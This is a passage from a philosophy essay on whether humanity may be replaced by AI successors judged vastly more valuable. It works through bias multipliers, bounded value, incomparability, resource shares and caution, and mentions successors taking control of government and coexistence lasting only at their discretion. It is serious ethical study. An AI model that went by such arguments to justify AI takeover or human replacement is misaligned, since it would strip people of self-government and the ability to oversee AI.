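Cohen's view allows the multiplier for humanity to differ from the multiplier for halls. A pleasure and a painting of equal value seem to have different premiums, so a conservative may consistently apply a multiplier of 1.2 to buildings and a billion to humanity. This answers the multiplier dilemma but not the argument from unlimited superiority, because a successor could be worth two billion times as much as we are. The conservative also needs a reason for setting the figure so high, other than that a lower one would fail to protect us.

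The most natural explanation is Cohen's remark that "they are us". The forum post *Why I Am Not a Successionist* bases its opposition to successionism on a preference for one's own kind. Its author prefers family members to random people with similar traits, and would not sterilise or kill them to replace them with people who were smarter, kinder and happier. This describes well how most people feel, but the post attributes the preference to biology, which explains where the preference comes from and doesn't justify its strength.

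Partiality toward our own families also seems to have limits. A mother may save her child instead of two strangers, and perhaps instead of ten, but few people think she may do so instead of a billion. One could reply that strangers would die if she didn't save them, whereas successors who never exist lose nothing. If so, the requirement that successors be vastly better than humanity depends less on partiality than on the claim that creating good lives matters less than protecting existing ones. That claim would also require a replacement for any ordinary person to be much better than that person, so humanity would no longer be a special case.

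The conservative also has to say what belongs to the kind. As Torres recounts, Nick Bostrom once defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count as human any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if they aren't biological. By either definition, AI successors could be part of humanity, in which case their taking over would not replace humanity. Torres warns that people who agree we should avoid human extinction may therefore agree on very little. Sauchelli suggests that if some AIs could be "some of us", a future in which only they survive might not always count as our extinction. Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’* that Frick leaves open what the survival of humanity consists in.

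A broad definition therefore gives the enormous multiplier to the successors as well, so it doesn't protect *Homo sapiens* from them. A narrow definition protects our species but invites Sutton's question of why DNA should matter so much. Gradual change also makes it hard to draw a line between the two. *Why I Am Not a Successionist* accepts an extremely gradual kind of human improvement. But a hundred generations, each slightly more intelligent and slightly more artificial than its parents, could end in beings no different from the successors we refused. If every generation counts as our kind, the premium offers no protection against this change, and if some don't, the multiplier drops from a billion to something ordinary between parents and children who are nearly alike.

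One reply is that it matters how the successors come about. Each generation would have raised the next and passed on its stories, as human generations already do, while a successor built in a laboratory might have no such connection to us. This distinction is reasonable and fits Cohen's interest in the history of things. But then continuity is what is worth preserving, and Danaher's artificial offspring might have it too.

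### A ceiling on value

The second premise of the argument from unlimited superiority, that successors could be worth any amount, is open to doubt. Each additional good life may add less value than the one before, so that the total approaches a ceiling. The premise holds only if value has no such ceiling. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how good the future could be, treats bounded and unbounded views of value separately.

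Let n be the number of good lives in billions, and suppose their total value is

V(n) = 100n/(n + 8).

In one example, eight billion lives are worth 50, and no number of lives could be worth more than 100. A successor population a million times as large as ours would be worth 99.9999, just under twice as much. If the bias multiplied humanity's value by 2, no successor population could outweigh humanity, however large it was. In general, if M is the ceiling and H is humanity's value before the bias is applied, any multiplier of at least M/H is enough.

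Much depends on how close humanity already is to the maximum possible value. If humanity were worth only 0.001 out of a possible 100, the multiplier would have to be 100,000, and the dilemma would return. Shiller thinks it very unlikely that evolution has given us nearly the best possible lives, and ordinary pains such as toothache give his view some support.

A ceiling also makes the value of our survival depend on distant strangers. Suppose that eight trillion happy aliens already live in another galaxy. By the same formula, their lives are worth about 99.9, and adding all of humanity raises the total by only 0.0001. If we were alone in the universe, we would add 50. It is hard to believe that our survival matters half a million times less because of aliens we would never meet. We could avoid this by giving each kind of life its own ceiling, so that the number of aliens doesn't affect how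 much human lives add. But then designers could create new kinds of successor, each with a separate ceiling, and if the number of kinds is unlimited, so is the total. Shiller expects artificial creatures to be far more varied than we are.

### Whether we can compare at such distances

Calling AI successors "a million times better" than humanity may also be meaningless. We can compare the value of two statues, and perhaps of a statue and a painting, but there may be no fact about how humanity's value compares with that of beings whose lives we cannot imagine. If neither is better, even a bias that only breaks ties would favour humanity.

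A debate in population ethics helps to explain an unwelcome implication of this reply. Many people think that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse, which philosophers call the intuition of neutrality. Frick discusses the philosopher John Broome's objection that this neutrality is "greedy", meaning that it can cancel out harms. Suppose we harm existing people and also add many new ones. If adding people is neutral because the larger and smaller worlds aren't comparable, then the harm and the additions together may also be neither better nor worse than doing nothing. Similarly, if humanity and its successors are incomparable, we can't say that replacing humanity makes things worse, so the objection to replacement has to rest entirely on the bias.

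A tie-breaker would also stop protecting humanity once the successors were clearly better. Shiller assumes that they could exceed us in every respect we care about, including love, art, insight and humour. The only thing they would lack is being us, and the premium was meant to measure how much that matters.

We should also be cautious about our reactions. Torres describes scope neglect, our tendency to respond to large numbers much as we do to smaller ones. We feel the difference between three deaths and four, but not between 1,984,723 and 1,984,724. So someone who is equally firm in refusing successors ten times as good and successors a million times as good may just be imagining roughly the same successors both times.

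### What replacement alone would add

If humans can keep a small share of the available resources while AI successors use the rest, as in Shiller's token communities, most of the successors' value would exist anyway. We should therefore ask how much more value there would be if they took our share as well, rather than compare all their value with humanity's.

Let f be the share of resources that humanity needs, and assume for now that value rises in proportion to resources. With everything, the successors are worth S. If they leave us our share, they are worth (1 − f)S, and we are worth H. Replacing us therefore adds fS and loses H, so the bias permits it only if

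fS > H + Δ(H).

The table shows this test applied to several cases, using a multiplier of 3. If the successors could use the sun's whole output, our share would be roughly one part in two billion, which is the fraction of the sun's light that reaches Earth.

| Successors' value with all resources | Humanity's share | Value they would get from our share | Should humanity stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000H | all of them | 1,000,000H | No |
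| 1,000,000H | one thousandth | 1,000H | No |
| 1,000,000H | one two-billionth | 0.0005H | Yes, even with no bias |
| 2 × 10¹⁵H | one two-billionth | 1,000,000H | No |

In the third row, a civilisation worth a million times as much as humanity may still produce less value from Earth's share of sunlight than we do, so being vastly better in total is not enough to justify replacing us. The last row contains the best objection. If the successors would be a million times better even with the same resources, leaving us our share would take only a tiny fraction of their total value, but that fraction is still a million times humanity's value. Someone who wants to maximise value will want the successors to have that last two-billionth of the sunlight too. Shiller's measure, well-being for a given amount of resources, was the right one for his purpose.

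A ceiling on total value would change the answer again. Using the same formula as before, suppose the successors could have eight million billion lives with all the resources, or 1 per cent fewer if they leave some to us. The last 1 per cent would raise the total by about a millionth of a unit. If humanity has a premium of 3 units, the gain from replacing us is about three million times too small to outweigh it. A small bias is then enough to protect us from vastly better successors, without any appeal to status or absolute priority. This depends on the premium staying at 3 while the value of additional lives shrinks. Cohen's distinction gives some support for that, because the premium concerns the existing thing and not its contribution to a total. But if the premium shrinks too, our protection again depends on how much the successors could do with our share.

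Coexistence may not preserve what we most value. Faggella's worthy successor is one that we would gladly prefer to have control the government and determine the future of life. Humans living under its protection might be comfortable and numerous but no longer decide anything important. If humanity's value lies partly in governing itself, preserving that value requires more than the land and energy we need to survive, and we might lose part of it without anyone dying. Coexistence could also be unstable, because an agreement to leave us Earth would last only as long as the successors chose to honour it. Forethought also considers trade and compromise between those who want different futures. Compromise seems to require unusually little sacrifice here, provided that someone can enforce it.

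### Caution about the successors

People may refuse successors because they doubt the successors would be better, not because they have a conservative bias, and an observer can find the two reasons hard to tell apart. Suppose successors have a probability p of being worth S, and otherwise are worth nothing because they have no experiences. If H is the value of what they would replace, someone with no bias should accept them only if pS > H, or S > H/p. When p is one in a thousand, this person makes the same choices as a conservative who is sure of the successors' value but requires it to be more than 1,000 times H.

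We can distinguish the cautious person from the conservative by asking what each would do if the doubts went away. The cautious person would accept successors that were certain to be slightly better, and the conservative would still refuse them. Shiller makes a similar point about critics who doubt that artificial minds are possible or that we could recognise them. He considers their doubts very reasonable but notes that they don't answer the moral question, so a better understanding of minds could force them to reconsider.

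Caution does not always protect humanity either. Suppose there is only a one in 10²⁰ chance that the successors would be worth 2 × 10⁴³ times as much as we are. Their expected value, the value multiplied by its probability, is still 2 × 10²³ times ours. One answer is that the probability should fall as the claimed value rises, since it is easier to believe that something is twice as good than that it is a trillion times as good. The probability would have to fall at least as fast as the value rises, which is plausible for many such claims but hard to prove for every possible successor.

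A simpler reason to wait is that we could replace humanity later if the case for it became convincing, but successors might be unable or unwilling to bring us back. If their civilisation would last a billion years, spending a thousand years finding out whether AIs are conscious and whether their lives are good would use one millionth of that time. A delay would lose more if successors were spreading through space and distant galaxies were moving out of reach, but even someone with no attachment to humanity should usually accept a small loss to avoid an irreversible mistake. The conservative needs the premium on existing value only if the successors turn out to be better after we have gathered the evidence.
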